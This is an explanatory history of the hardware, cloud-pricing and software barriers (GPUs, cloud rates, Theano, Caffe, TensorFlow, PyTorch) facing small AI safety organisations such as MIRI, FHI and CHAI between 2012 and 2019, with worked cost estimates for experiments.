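# Compute, model access and software tools as barriers to AI safety research, 2012 to 2019

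## What a neural-network experiment needed and who worked on AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and especially how to make a system that outperforms people still do what people want. Much of it today consists of experiments on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most AI safety research in the 2010s did not involve such experiments.

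Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had its breakthrough in 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the next seven years, neural networks became the dominant method in most of AI. The small organisations that worried about advanced AI published mathematics, philosophy and strategy, and for years ran few experiments on neural networks.

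One proposed reason is that the groups lacked the means to run neural-network experiments. Neural networks train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications in parallel, and GPUs were expensive. The software was immature, and companies kept many of their strongest models to themselves. The rival explanations are that the groups had theoretical commitments that experiments would not have served, that they doubted deep learning would lead to general AI, and that they feared speeding AI up. *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective, connects this fear to the field's plan, which was to advance alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) ahead of raw capability.

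There was also a shortage of people. David Krueger, who began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that as far as he knows he was the second person ever to enter AI largely out of worry about human extinction. Only a handful of research groups then worked on deep learning, and talk of an AI takeover was even more marginal. If his recollection is even roughly right, very few people in 2013 could have run a neural-network experiment for the sake of safety.

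### What an experiment consists of

To test whether small changes to a photograph can fool a network that labels photographs, a researcher first needs photographs with correct labels. AlexNet was trained on about 1.2 million of them. She also needs a network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the network's first labels are effectively random too.

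Training changes the weights. The computer takes a small batch of pictures, runs them through the network (the forward pass) and scores how wrong the answers are. This score is the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which tells how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved a little. Finally it shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

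new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient of the loss for that weight)

Then it takes the next batch, and the loop repeats thousands or millions of times, usually with many passes over the whole data set. A researcher could derive the gradients by hand, and some once did, but software libraries called frameworks compute them by automatic differentiation, so the researcher only has to describe the forward pass. The frameworks that matter for this period are Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch.

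Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has that file and a description of the layers can run, inspect and change the model without the original data or hardware.

She can only now begin on her actual question, by altering pictures and recording how the network responds. One trained network is seldom enough, because a result that appears with one random seed may vanish with another. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, including the initial weights and the order of the batches. Comparing two training methods with five seeds each takes ten full runs. Other runs fail before those because of a bug or a badly chosen step size, and they rarely appear in the published paper.

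### Training a model and using one

Training costs far more than use, and the size of the gap matters a great deal for what a small group could do. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), an analysis by the San Francisco laboratory of how much computation well-known AI results had consumed, gives a simple way to count:

training operations = multiply-adds in one forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × number of passes over the data

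The factor of 2 is needed because each multiply-add is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which takes about twice as much work because the computer needs gradients for both a layer's weights and its inputs. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image in the forward pass and trained on 1.2 million images, with 90 passes through the full set, for a total of roughly 470 quadrillion operations.

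OpenAI checked this estimate against AlexNet's training time. AlexNet's designers had reported training for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, consumer GPUs sold for playing video games. If the cards reached a third of their theoretical speed, the run took about 500 quadrillion operations, which agrees well with the first estimate. The run took 240 to 288 GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), with a midpoint of 264.

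Using the trained AlexNet takes far less computation than training it. By the same formula, training took as much arithmetic as 324 million forward passes. Running the trained model on 10,000 test pictures takes 10,000 forward passes, about 1/32,000 as much. At the same efficiency, a single GPU would need half a minute for the test and eleven days for the training.

Adaptation, or fine-tuning, falls between the two. A researcher takes a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained, and continues training it on her own small data set. Ten passes over 10,000 pictures would take about a thousandth as long as the original run, or about fifteen minutes.

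A group that could download suitable weights needed far less compute than one that had to train a model from scratch. But a large pretrained model still had to fit in the memory of the card that ran it, however little computation the experiment required. Some questions were also about training itself, such as whether a different loss would have produced a safer model or when in training an unwanted behavior appeared. To answer those, researchers had to train a model, even if only a small one.

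Training runs also varied enormously in size. By OpenAI's estimate, DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error, needed about 1/200 as much computation as AlexNet. Its running time was much longer than this suggests, because the computer also had to simulate the game and small networks leave a GPU partly idle. A Google project that searched automatically for good network designs used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or more than half a million GPU-hours. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of 2017, used about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design on which later language models rest, used only about 16 times as much as AlexNet. These estimates are accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the range.

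The resource explanation does not fit the dates well. From 2012 to 2014, according to OpenAI, most of the headline results used between one and eight GPUs. The leading runs moved out of reach only afterwards, with computation doubling every 3.4 months. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that by 2020 one of the largest models had used 600,000 times the computing power of the 2012 breakthrough. If hardware had been the main constraint on safety groups, one would expect them to have done most of their neural-network work early, when two gaming cards were enough to match the best laboratories in the world, and less as the gap widened. Instead, they did more as the gap widened. The price of chips cannot explain this, but poor software and the lack of trained people may explain part of it, as both were at their worst in the early years.

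### The groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent charity in Berkeley, California, was the oldest of the groups. It was founded in 2000 and turned to mathematical research in 2013, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In May 2016 MIRI announced that half of its small team (three people) would take up problems framed around machine learning. The pseudonymous charity reviewer Larks judged in the *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* that MIRI's published work had changed less than the announcement suggested. Its estimated budget for 2019 was about $4.8 million.

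The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on many large-scale risks besides AI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, granted it $13.4 million over three years, much of it for AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. CHAI planned to spend about $3 million in 2019.

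Ought, an independent nonprofit in San Francisco, studied how to break hard questions into small pieces that people, and eventually machines, could answer separately. Its early experiments used human participants, and its projected 2019 budget was about $1 million. AI Impacts, a forecasting project in Berkeley, spent around $90,000 in 2018 on two part-time employees.

Unlike the others on the list, OpenAI serves as a comparison, showing what safety researchers did when their own organization had plenty of hardware. It was a nonprofit from its founding in December 2015 until March 2019, when it set up a profit-making arm, and it had a safety team throughout. But its backers, notably Elon Musk, gave it the means to train some of the largest models of the day.

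MIRI and Ought had to buy or rent whatever computing they used. FHI and CHAI belonged to universities that owned shared machines, and CHAI also had a computer science department whose students routinely trained neural networks. FHI was part of a philosophy faculty, and a university cluster is of limited help to a group without colleagues nearby who know how to use it.

The published record partly fits this division. Riedel and Deibel's database of research on the safety of transformative AI includes about 360 conventionally published items from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a safety focus. The largest contributors of technical work were CHAI, FHI, OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. None was a small independent charity. One would expect this if access to hardware decided who did research, but equally if universities and company laboratories simply employed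 more people whose careers depended on publishing. The count also leaves out blog posts, where MIRI put much of its work, and "technical" covers theory as well as experiments. FHI's share included a good deal of pure mathematics that needed no GPU.

Who worked on AI safety also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. In his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, names interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong) as relevant to alignment, but he barely covers them because he had not been following those fields. Both relied heavily on neural-network experiments, and people outside the safety organisations did most of the work. The puzzle therefore concerns the small groups in particular, since others were running experiments relevant to safety.

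### When a barrier was binding

Nearly every research group would like more computers, so a shortage alone explains little. A barrier constrained a group only if removing it would have changed what the group did. For that to be true, the experiment must have been expensive relative to the group's budget, the group must have wanted to run it, and no cheaper substitute could have answered the same question.

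The relevant cost is that of the whole experiment, including repeat runs with different random seeds, failed runs and the weeks spent getting the software to work. For organisations that spent most of their money on staff, it makes sense to compare this cost with a salary. If a set of runs cost less than a month's pay for the researcher who designed it, hardware was at most a minor obstacle.

Whether a group wanted to run experiments is harder to establish. Research plans, job advertisements, grant applications and complaints are all evidence, but what a group wants depends partly on what it can afford. A charity that expects never to afford GPUs may hire mathematicians, and five years later nobody on its staff wants to train a network, so a shortage of money looks like a preference for theory. The best available check is whether the group's research changed when its budget grew. If it didn't,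 the preference was probably real, though a group staffed by mathematicians would need more than a year to switch to engineers.

Substitutes included a smaller network, a pretrained model, a toy environment, or a co-author with an account on a university cluster. How well they worked depended on the research question. Small image classifiers make strange mistakes just as large ones do, so a researcher can study those mistakes with little compute. But studying whether a model can persuade a human judge of a false conclusion requires a model that can argue. The text generator that impressed Krueger in Hinton's online course in 2012 wrote one character at a time, and its prose was rambling and largely incoherent.

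In that last case, the obstacle was that no model in the world was good enough for the question. More money could pay for a costly experiment, and a developer could make a closed model available by publishing its weights, but neither would solve this problem. A safety group in that position had a reason to wait, or to work on theory in the meantime, however many GPUs it could afford.

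## GPU prices, cloud rates and what experiments cost

Hardware is the easiest barrier to put a price on. Shops and cloud companies published their prices, and many papers reported how long their models took to train. These figures give a fairly close estimate of what an experiment cost in 2013 or 2017.

### Buying a card

The cheapest hardware for neural-network research was a gaming card. Nvidia, whose chips nearly all neural-network researchers used, launched the GTX 580 in November 2010 at $499 (Smith, 2010, *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580*). AlexNet, the breakthrough of 2012, was trained on two of these cards, each with 3 gigabytes of memory instead of the standard 1.5. The pair therefore cost a little over $1,000, not including the desktop computer that held them.

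Prices of the best gaming cards rose slowly after that, while their speed rose about sevenfold. The launch prices for 2012 and 2013 come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX Titan, Part 1*, and the later ones come from Smith (2017), *NVIDIA Unveils GeForce GTX 1080 Ti*. The speeds below are theoretical and given in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Real training runs reach perhaps a third of them.

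| Card | Launch | Price | Teraflops | Memory | Price per teraflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | $499 | 1.6 | 1.5 GB | $316 |
| GTX 680 | March 2012 | $499 | 3.1 | 2 GB | $161 |
| GTX Titan | February 2013 | $999 | 4.5 | 6 GB | $222 |
| GTX 980 Ti | June 2015 | $649 | 6.1 | 6 GB | $106 |
| GTX 1080 | May 2016 | $599 | 9.0 | 8 GB | $67 |
| Titan X | August 2016 | $1,200 | 11.0 | 12 GB | $109 |
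| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | $699 | 11.3 | 11 GB | $62 |

A GPU's memory limited the size of the network it could train, however long the researcher was willing to wait. During training, the card has to hold every weight and its gradient. With Adam, a very common update rule, it also holds two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per number, that makes 16 bytes per weight, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. A GTX 1080 Ti could therefore train at most about 700 million weights in the ordinary way, and in practice fewer. AlexNet, with about 60 million, fitted easily. The largest version of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, so by this count it needed 24 gigabytes to train but only 6 to run.

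For part of the period, buyers could not get cards at these prices because cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by running repetitive calculations, were buying them in bulk. Digital Trends reported in mid-2017 that a $230 card from Nvidia's rival AMD cost as much as $700 in some shops. A second surge began that December. Kotaku found the GTX 1080, normally $550, selling for more than $1,000, and PC Gamer's *Hang onto your graphics cards, as cryptocurrency mining spikes GPUs prices* reported in January 2018 that many shops had run out of the 1080 Ti. According to PBS's *Cryptocurrencies Are Interfering with the Search for ET*, radio astronomers found that grant budgets from months or years before no longer covered the GPUs they needed.

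Doubling the price would have added about $2,800 to the cost of four GTX 1080 Ti cards. That would have been annoying for a small charity but hardly a reason to abandon a research programme, especially since cloud prices were falling in the same months.

Around the end of 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for the software that runs its gaming cards to ban their use in data centres for anything except blockchain processing. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) compared the $699 GTX 1080 Ti with the Tesla V100, Nvidia's data-centre card, which cost over $9,000. A technician at an academic medical research facility complained to The Register that much research data did not need the Tesla's double-precision arithmetic. Neural networks generally don't need it either, so gaming cards suited them well.

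Nvidia answered that it did not intend to prohibit research below data-centre scale, and Fortune (2018) relayed its view that most academic projects were too small to count. But Nvidia did enforce the clause against hosting companies. TechPowerUp reported that Sakura Internet, a large Japanese host, suspended new orders for servers with Titan X cards after a written notice. A charity could still use a few cards of its own, but it lost the chance to rent gaming cards from big hosts, which could have charged much less for them than for Teslas.

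### Renting by the hour

Amazon started renting out GPUs in November 2010, with two Tesla M2050s in each machine. In All Things Distributed's *Expanding the Cloud* (2010), the company presented pay-as-you-go pricing as the answer for organisations that had wanted GPUs but been put off by the investment. In November 2013 Amazon added the G2 at $0.65 an hour, about a quarter of the price of the older machines according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA GRID GPUs Available for Amazon EC2* (2013). Its reviewer rented a G2 and found a chip much like the GTX 680 with 3 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia had designed the chip for graphics, and the reviewer thought it was probably a step backwards for scientific computing.

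Amazon (2016) announced the P2 on 30 September 2016, this time naming artificial intelligence among the intended uses. Rama's *AWS Launches GPU Instances for AI, Big Data Workloads* lists prices of $0.90 an hour for one GPU, $14.40 for sixteen, and as little as $0.425 for a customer who committed in advance. The P2 ran on the Tesla K80, a board with two GPUs. The smallest machine had one of those GPUs, with 12 gigabytes of memory, as much as the $1,200 Titan X. Below, "a K80" means one of these GPUs, as it does in most price lists.

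Amazon began offering V100 GPUs in its cloud in October 2017. Feldman (2017), in *Amazon is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances*, reported a price of $24.48 an hour for eight GPUs, with proportionally lower prices for one or four, which works out to $3.06 an hour for a single GPU.

Other companies undercut Amazon. Around the time Google began renting out GPUs in early 2017, the specialist host Nimbix charged $1.06 an hour for a server with both halves of a K80, according to TOP500's *Google Rolls Out GPU Cloud Service*. In September 2017, Google charged $0.70 an hour for a K80 and $2.30 for the newer P100 (ServeTheHome, *Google Cloud Platform Now has NVIDIA Tesla P100 GPU Nodes*, 2017). On 20 November it cut these prices to $0.45 and $1.46 (SiliconANGLE, *Google cuts prices for graphics chip power on its cloud*, 2017).

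Google then began renting out interruptible machines cheaply, on condition that it could take them back at any moment. eWeek's *Google's Preemptible GPUs Provide Extra Performance at a Huge Discount* gives a price of $0.22 an hour for an interruptible K80 in January 2018, and this dropped to $0.135 that June. Kleban (2018), in *Introducing improved pricing for Preemptible GPUs*, recommended them for fault-tolerant work such as machine learning. A researcher whose program saved its weights every half hour would lose at most half an hour of training to each interruption. At $0.135, the lowest listed hourly price for a K80 without a long commitment was about 70 per cent below Amazon's committed rate from less than two years earlier, and 85 per cent below its ordinary rate.

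Buying was still cheaper for anyone who trained networks constantly. A GTX 1080 Ti cost as much as 777 hours on a P2 and in theory was 2.6 times as fast. Ignoring electricity and the rest of the computer, it would pay for itself in about 300 hours of use, or less than two weeks. Renting made more sense for a group that needed twenty GPUs over a weekend and then none for a month.

### Free computing

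By 2018 a researcher could get a fair amount of GPU time for free. Google's Colaboratory, or Colab, let anyone write and run code in a web browser on Google's machines. TensorFlow's *Colab* (2018) described it as free, with no setup. KDnuggets' *Fast.ai Lesson 1 on Google Colab (Free GPU)* (2018) reported that it offered a K80 GPU for 12 hours at a time. That was plenty of time to adapt a pretrained network or train a small one. For longer runs, users had to save the weights and resume in a new session.

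New customers of Google's paid cloud also got $300 in credit, as NVIDIA noted when it publicised the price cut. At $0.45 an hour, the credit covered about 667 hours on a K80.

Researchers could apply for larger gifts. In May 2017 Google offered them free use of 1,000 TPUs, the chips it designs for neural networks, through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, and expected them to share their findings. Nvidia gave individual graphics cards to academics, which is why many papers of the time thank the company for a Titan X. Amazon offered research credits, aimed mainly at universities. As university groups, FHI and CHAI were better placed to benefit from the academic schemes than MIRI or Ought.

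Most of this help came in 2017 and 2018, so Colab could not have affected whether a group chose to hire an engineer or a mathematician in 2014.

### The price of one experiment

The computing bill for a set of runs is roughly

cost = GPU-hours per run × hourly rate × seeds × tuning runs

where "tuning runs" is the number of settings the researcher tries, such as different step sizes. With five seeds and ten settings, that means fifty runs. This is a generous allowance. Most researchers would try the ten settings with one seed each and then repeat only the best with four more, for fourteen runs in all.

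AlexNet took 264 GPU-hours to train. The 2017 transformer paper reports that the smaller of its two main models, a translation model with about 65 million weights, trained for 12 hours on eight P100s, or 96 GPU-hours. A 2016 DeepMind paper on a faster method gives the training time of DQN, an earlier agent that played Atari games, as eight days on one GPU, or 192 GPU-hours, for each game.

| Experiment | GPU-hours per run | Hourly rate | One run | 14 runs | 50 runs |
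|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 264 | $0.65 (Amazon G2, 2013) | $172 | $2,402 | $8,580 |
| Small transformer | 96 | $1.46 (Google P100, late 2017) | $140 | $1,962 | $7,008 |
| DQN, one Atari game | 192 | $0.90 (Amazon P2, 2016) | $173 | $2,419 | $8,640 |

The AlexNet figure assumes that a G2 did as much work per hour as a GTX 580. Training AlexNet on a K80 running at a third of its theoretical speed would have taken only about 95 hours and cost $86 at Amazon's 2016 rate.

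Plenty of influential research cost about this much or less. According to OpenAI, "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", an early and much-cited attempt to see what the layers of an image network respond to, took 12 days of training on one GTX 580, which would have cost $187 on a G2. The experiments behind dropout, a standard way to stop a network memorising its training data, needed four days on one card, or $62. OpenAI also estimated that the first generative adversarial networks, which produce images by pitting two networks against each other, needed no more than about as much compute as AlexNet. VGG was among the more expensive projects, but its 15 days on four cards still come to only $936, and other researchers used its weights for years afterwards.

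Deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) got expensive faster. By OpenAI's count, the arithmetic in the first, smaller version of DQN would take little more than an hour on one GTX 580, so simulating the game probably took up much of the eight days the later version took. Researchers usually trained on more than one game. Running DQN on the 57 games of the usual benchmark cost about $9,850 for one seed and $49,000 for five, which was too much for a small group to spend casually.

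Researchers could reduce computing costs by using fewer games or a better method. In a 2016 DeepMind paper, a new agent outscored DQN after one day on 16 ordinary processor cores, with no GPU. Matthew Rahtz, an independent researcher, spent about $850 on computing, including failed runs, to reproduce one deep reinforcement learning paper.

### Two price worlds

OpenAI found that the compute used to train headline AI models doubled every 3.4 months. (*Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, by AI Impacts, quotes 3.5 months, the figure in the first version of OpenAI's analysis.) Better chips explained only part of this growth. It came mostly from researchers learning to use more chips at once and from the largest laboratories becoming willing to pay for them.

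Training AlexNet on rented K80s would have cost $86. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute, which would have cost about $26 million on the same GPUs, or nearer $3 million on V100s running at a third of their top speed for neural networks. DeepMind paid neither price, because it belonged to Google and used Google's TPUs. OpenAI guessed that the largest runs of early 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, which the owners could reuse afterwards.

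OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, was training on 256 P100 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores in mid-2018. At Google's ordinary rate, the GPUs alone would have cost about $9,000 a day. By April 2019, OpenAI put the program's total training compute at 800 petaflop/s-days, roughly 140,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet.

GPT-2 was far cheaper to train. OpenAI did not publish the cost, but two recent graduates who replicated the model in 2019 using free Google credits put the cost of their version at about $50,000. That is about as much as it cost to train DQN on the full Atari benchmark with five seeds.

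*AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a note by Alex Lyzhov, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a run about 100 times the size of the one for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Lyzhov thought GPT-3 might have cost $5 million to $12 million to train.

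Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied the whole history using 123 systems, where OpenAI had used 15. They found that training compute doubled about every six months in the deep learning era. Over seven years, doubling every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had estimated, produces about a thousand times more growth than doubling every 5.7 months. They also argued that OpenAI had combined two separate trends: compute for ordinary systems kept growing as before, while from late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, a few large companies trained models with far more compute.

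In 2016 the fitted line for ordinary systems stood at about six AlexNets, or a little over $500 on K80s. The line for large-scale systems began at about 8,000 AlexNets, or nearly $700,000. Sevilla and colleagues write that they are not confident in the distinction between the two groups. They first chose the large-scale systems by intuition, then found a statistical rule that fitted the choice. But the costs vary widely whether the systems are fitted with one line or two.

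Training the model in a typical well-known paper was also getting more expensive. The compute required doubled about every six months and reached around 400 times AlexNet's by the start of 2019. That much compute cost nearly $18,000 on K80s at Google's rate of $0.45 an hour, or about $5,300 on interruptible K80s. For a group that wanted to keep up with such papers, the bill grew much faster than hardware prices fell.

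Costs fell for a group with a question about a network of fixed size, because hardware got cheaper and newer methods needed less computation. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. In translation, the transformer beat a leading system from three years earlier with 61 times less. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy had cost $172 on a G2 in 2013. In 2019 it should in principle have taken two hours on an interruptible K80, at a cost of about 30 cents, though the real figure may have been a few dollars because small networks use a GPU less efficiently.

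Eight rented GPUs were 1/32 of the number that OpenAI Five trained on in mid-2018, and the gap has since become much larger. *Slowdown After 2028* projects 400,000 to 500,000 far faster chips at one OpenAI site in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's total compute is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of 2022.

### A GPU in a charity's budget

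MIRI spent $2.1 million in 2017, according to MIRI (2018). Renting a K80 continuously for a year at $0.90 an hour cost $7,884, or 0.38 per cent of that. This was enough time to train AlexNet about 90 times, or DQN on 45 games. Eight V100s for a year cost about $214,000, or 10 per cent of MIRI's spending, which it could have afforded but would have had to consider carefully.

MIRI could have paid for GPUs more easily in 2018 than in 2017. By its own account, it had planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 but spent just over $3.75 million because donations were unexpectedly large. Most of the extra money went to recruitment workshops, interns, a new office and raises for underpaid staff. Securing and fitting out the office took about $300,000 more than planned, enough to rent eight V100s for well over a year. MIRI also spent about $170,000 of the extra money on internships for nine people,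 who stayed two and a half months on average. That is about $7,600 per intern per month, roughly the cost of renting a K80 for a year.

In the early years of deep learning, MIRI had less money and GPUs delivered less computing power per dollar. Even if MIRI had only $500,000 to spend in 2014, less than a quarter of its 2017 budget, running a G2 instance all year would have cost $5,694, or 1.1 per cent of that amount. Two GTX 580s at their launch price would have cost 0.2 per cent. AI Impacts spent $90,000 in 2018. A GTX 1080 Ti would have cost less than 1 per cent of that, and renting a K80 on Google's cloud all year would have cost 4.4 per cent.

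A charity the size of MIRI could not have paid to train AlphaGo Zero, since even the low estimate of $3 million is more than MIRI's total spending in 2017. It could have paid for a $50,000 replication of GPT-2, which was 2.4 per cent of that spending, and for almost any experiment on image classifiers, small language models or a few Atari games.

Staff were the larger expense. In the Bay Area, an engineer who could keep eight V100s in use would have cost a charity about as much as the GPUs themselves, if it could find one willing to leave industry.

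## Software frameworks and the time it took to make experiments work

A charity that could afford a GPU still needed somebody to program it. The software for this improved greatly between 2012 and 2019, and by 2019 a beginner could define and train a small image classifier in a few dozen lines of code. But much of the safety research of the time was about agents that learn by trial and error, and experiments on these agents stayed slow and unreliable even with good software.

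### What a framework does

Training needs the gradient of the loss for every weight. For a single neuron this is easy enough to find by hand. Suppose the neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w, adds a second learned number b, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The loss is the squared difference between the output and a target t:

loss = (max(0, w × x + b) − t)²

If x = 3, w = 0.5, b = 0.5 and t = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 1. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for w as the product of the derivatives of all the steps between w and the loss. Squaring contributes 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, the max function contributes 1 because its input is positive, and the multiplication contributes x, which is 3. The gradient for w is therefore 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, and the gradient for b is 2. With a step size of 0.01, w moves from 0.5 to 0.44 and b from 0.5 to 0.48. The output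 falls to 1.8 and the loss to 0.64.

A framework gets the same numbers using a built-in derivative rule for each elementary operation. It records the operations and their results as it computes the loss. Then it goes through the record in reverse, from the loss to the weights, and applies each operation's rule to the gradient it has so far. The last column of this table therefore reads from the bottom up.

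| Operation | Result going forward | Derivative rule | Gradient going backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = w × x | 1.5 | multiply by x | 6, for w |
| z = m + b | 2 | pass on unchanged to both | 2, for m and for b |
| a = max(0, z) | 2 | pass on if z is positive, otherwise 0 | 2, for z |
| d = a − t | 1 | pass on unchanged | 2, for a |
| loss = d² | 1 | multiply by 2d | 2, for d |

If the researcher replaces the max function with a smooth curve, she has to redo the gradient calculation by hand, whereas a framework applies a different rule. Using a framework also avoids mistakes in the gradient, which usually don't stop the program from running but make the network learn badly.

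The backward order keeps the work manageable in large networks. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a table of a million derivatives, one for each pair of input and output. Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016) explain in *Theano* that the software never has to write out this table. It only needs the product of the table and the gradient from the layer above, which is a list of 1,000 numbers.

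Frameworks also turn these operations into instructions for a GPU, a job that otherwise calls for a specialist programmer.

### From cuda-convnet to PyTorch

Alex Krizhevsky, AlexNet's lead designer, released his own GPU code as cuda-convnet. It was fast, and a newcomer who wanted a network much like AlexNet could start from it. But according to the comparison of frameworks in *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014), it ran only on GPUs and came without trained weights, and Krizhevsky had stopped developing it by 2014. Its routine for convolution, the sliding-window operation central to image networks, accepted only certain shapes of input. Anyone who wanted a new type of layer had to write GPU code for it, including the code to compute its gradient.

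Theano, a Python library that researchers at the University of Montreal had been developing since 2008, let a student invent a network and train it without working out the gradients by hand. By late 2012, it could derive gradients from whatever formula the user typed in, even through loops, and run the result on a GPU (Bastien, Lamblin and colleagues, 2012, *Theano*).

Theano's way of working made errors hard to trace. A user first described the whole calculation with symbols that held no numbers, then compiled it, and then ran it. Writing z = a + b added a step to the plan without computing anything. If a and b had incompatible sizes, the error might not appear until the program ran. By then the compiler had rewritten the plan, so the message could refer to something the user had never typed. Bastien and colleagues, who developed Theano, conceded in a comparison with its rival Torch7 that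 Theano's error messages were "not always" informative.

Researchers also had to wait for code to compile each time they tried to fix a bug. Al-Rfou and colleagues, writing for the same project four years later, report that improvements had cut the time needed to compile some nested loops from hours to minutes. The time Theano spent optimising its plan still grew faster than the plan's size. A setting that shortened compilation made image networks 10 to 25 per cent slower to train, which the developers thought a reasonable trade-off while a model was still changing.

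Torch7 ran each line of code immediately and let users stack ready-made layers freely. Researchers at Facebook, Google and New York University relied on it. It did not differentiate elementary operations automatically, so users had to derive the gradient by hand for each new kind of layer until an add-on called Autograd automated this around the end of 2015. Torch7 also used Lua, a language few scientists knew. From 2014, most new frameworks offered a Python interface because Python had many free packages for statistics, plotting and data handling.

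Researchers in Berkeley released Caffe at the end of 2013. Users defined a network by listing its layers in a configuration file, and a standard network required no programming. Caffe came with trained weights for AlexNet and could switch between a CPU and a GPU with a single setting. Its developers, Jia and colleagues, wrote that replicating a published result could take a researcher or engineer months, and they provided trained models to spare people that work. Caffe's backward pass also computed gradients for a layer's inputs, which researchers need to find the small changes to a photograph that fool a classifier, so the software of 2014 was good enough for studying that safety question.

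Caffe was much less convenient for anything unusual. Bahrampour, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested five frameworks at the engineering company Bosch in *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Software Frameworks*. They found Caffe the easiest for standard networks, but needed four configuration files and a few tricks to train three small networks one after another with it. Caffe also did not yet officially support recurrent networks, the usual choice for text at the time.

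Google released TensorFlow in November 2015. It had a Python interface and automatic differentiation, and, like Theano, it required users to define a computation before running it. The early version was slow. On a Titan X, Bahrampour and colleagues measured 742 milliseconds for one batch of AlexNet training in TensorFlow, compared with 406 in Torch using Nvidia's standard library and 286 in Torch using Facebook's. By the spring of 2016, Al-Rfou and colleagues found TensorFlow, Torch and Theano roughly equal on image networks. For a few months, the choice of framework could therefore double a computing bill, about the same effect as buying the previous year's graphics card instead of the current one.

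Keras, released in 2015, ran on top of Theano and later TensorFlow. Its users built a network layer by layer in a few lines of Python and rarely had to think about the underlying computation graph. Bahrampour and colleagues recommended such add-ons because it was hard to learn to use Theano efficiently.

Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017, combining Torch's immediate execution with Python and full automatic differentiation. PyTorch runs each line at once and records the operations as they happen, so a researcher can print any value partway through a calculation or stop the program there to inspect it. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, argue that older frameworks, which required the whole calculation to be defined before it ran, had gained speed but were harder to debug and less flexible. They were willing to lose 10 per cent of speed for a much simpler tool, but not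 to lose half. Chainer, a Japanese framework, had worked the same way as PyTorch since 2015 but ran more slowly. Paszke and colleagues count 296 submissions to a leading 2019 conference that mentioned PyTorch, and *Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning* (2020) calls it more intuitive than TensorFlow for people used to ordinary Python.

Every framework was a chore to install. Each release worked only with certain versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and a researcher could lose a day to a mismatch. Some companies rented out machines with everything already installed. In 2018 FloydHub charged $1.20 an hour for one with a K80 GPU, when a similar machine without the software cost about $0.85 from Google.

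Theano could already differentiate automatically in 2012. Later frameworks added quick feedback, readable errors and a growing supply of working code to copy, but they did not make any important experiment mathematically possible that had not been before. These additions mattered most to people without an experienced colleague nearby. Krueger, the early safety-minded student at Montreal, was at the university where Theano's developers worked, while a mathematician at a charity in Berkeley would have relied on a mailing list for help.

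Some people in safety circles knew the tools well enough to contribute to them. The 2016 Theano paper lists more than a hundred authors, including Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Salvatier of AI Impacts. Two names are weak evidence, and Salvatier may have contributed because he also co-wrote PyMC3, a statistics package built on Theano. Still, they suggest that at least some people near the safety groups could have used a framework before TensorFlow.

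### Somewhere to test an agent

A reinforcement learning experiment needs an environment in which the agent can act and earn rewards. The Arcade Learning Environment, which academics published in 2013, provided one for free by letting a program play old Atari games. It gave the agent the screen image and the score, and accepted joystick moves as input.

MuJoCo, a physics simulator from 2012, did the same for simulated robots. A licence cost an individual several hundred dollars a year, about as much as renting a K80 GPU from Amazon for a month in 2016. The fee irritated hobbyists but was a minor expense for an institute. OpenAI released free substitutes for several of the MuJoCo tasks in 2017, and DeepMind made MuJoCo free in 2021.

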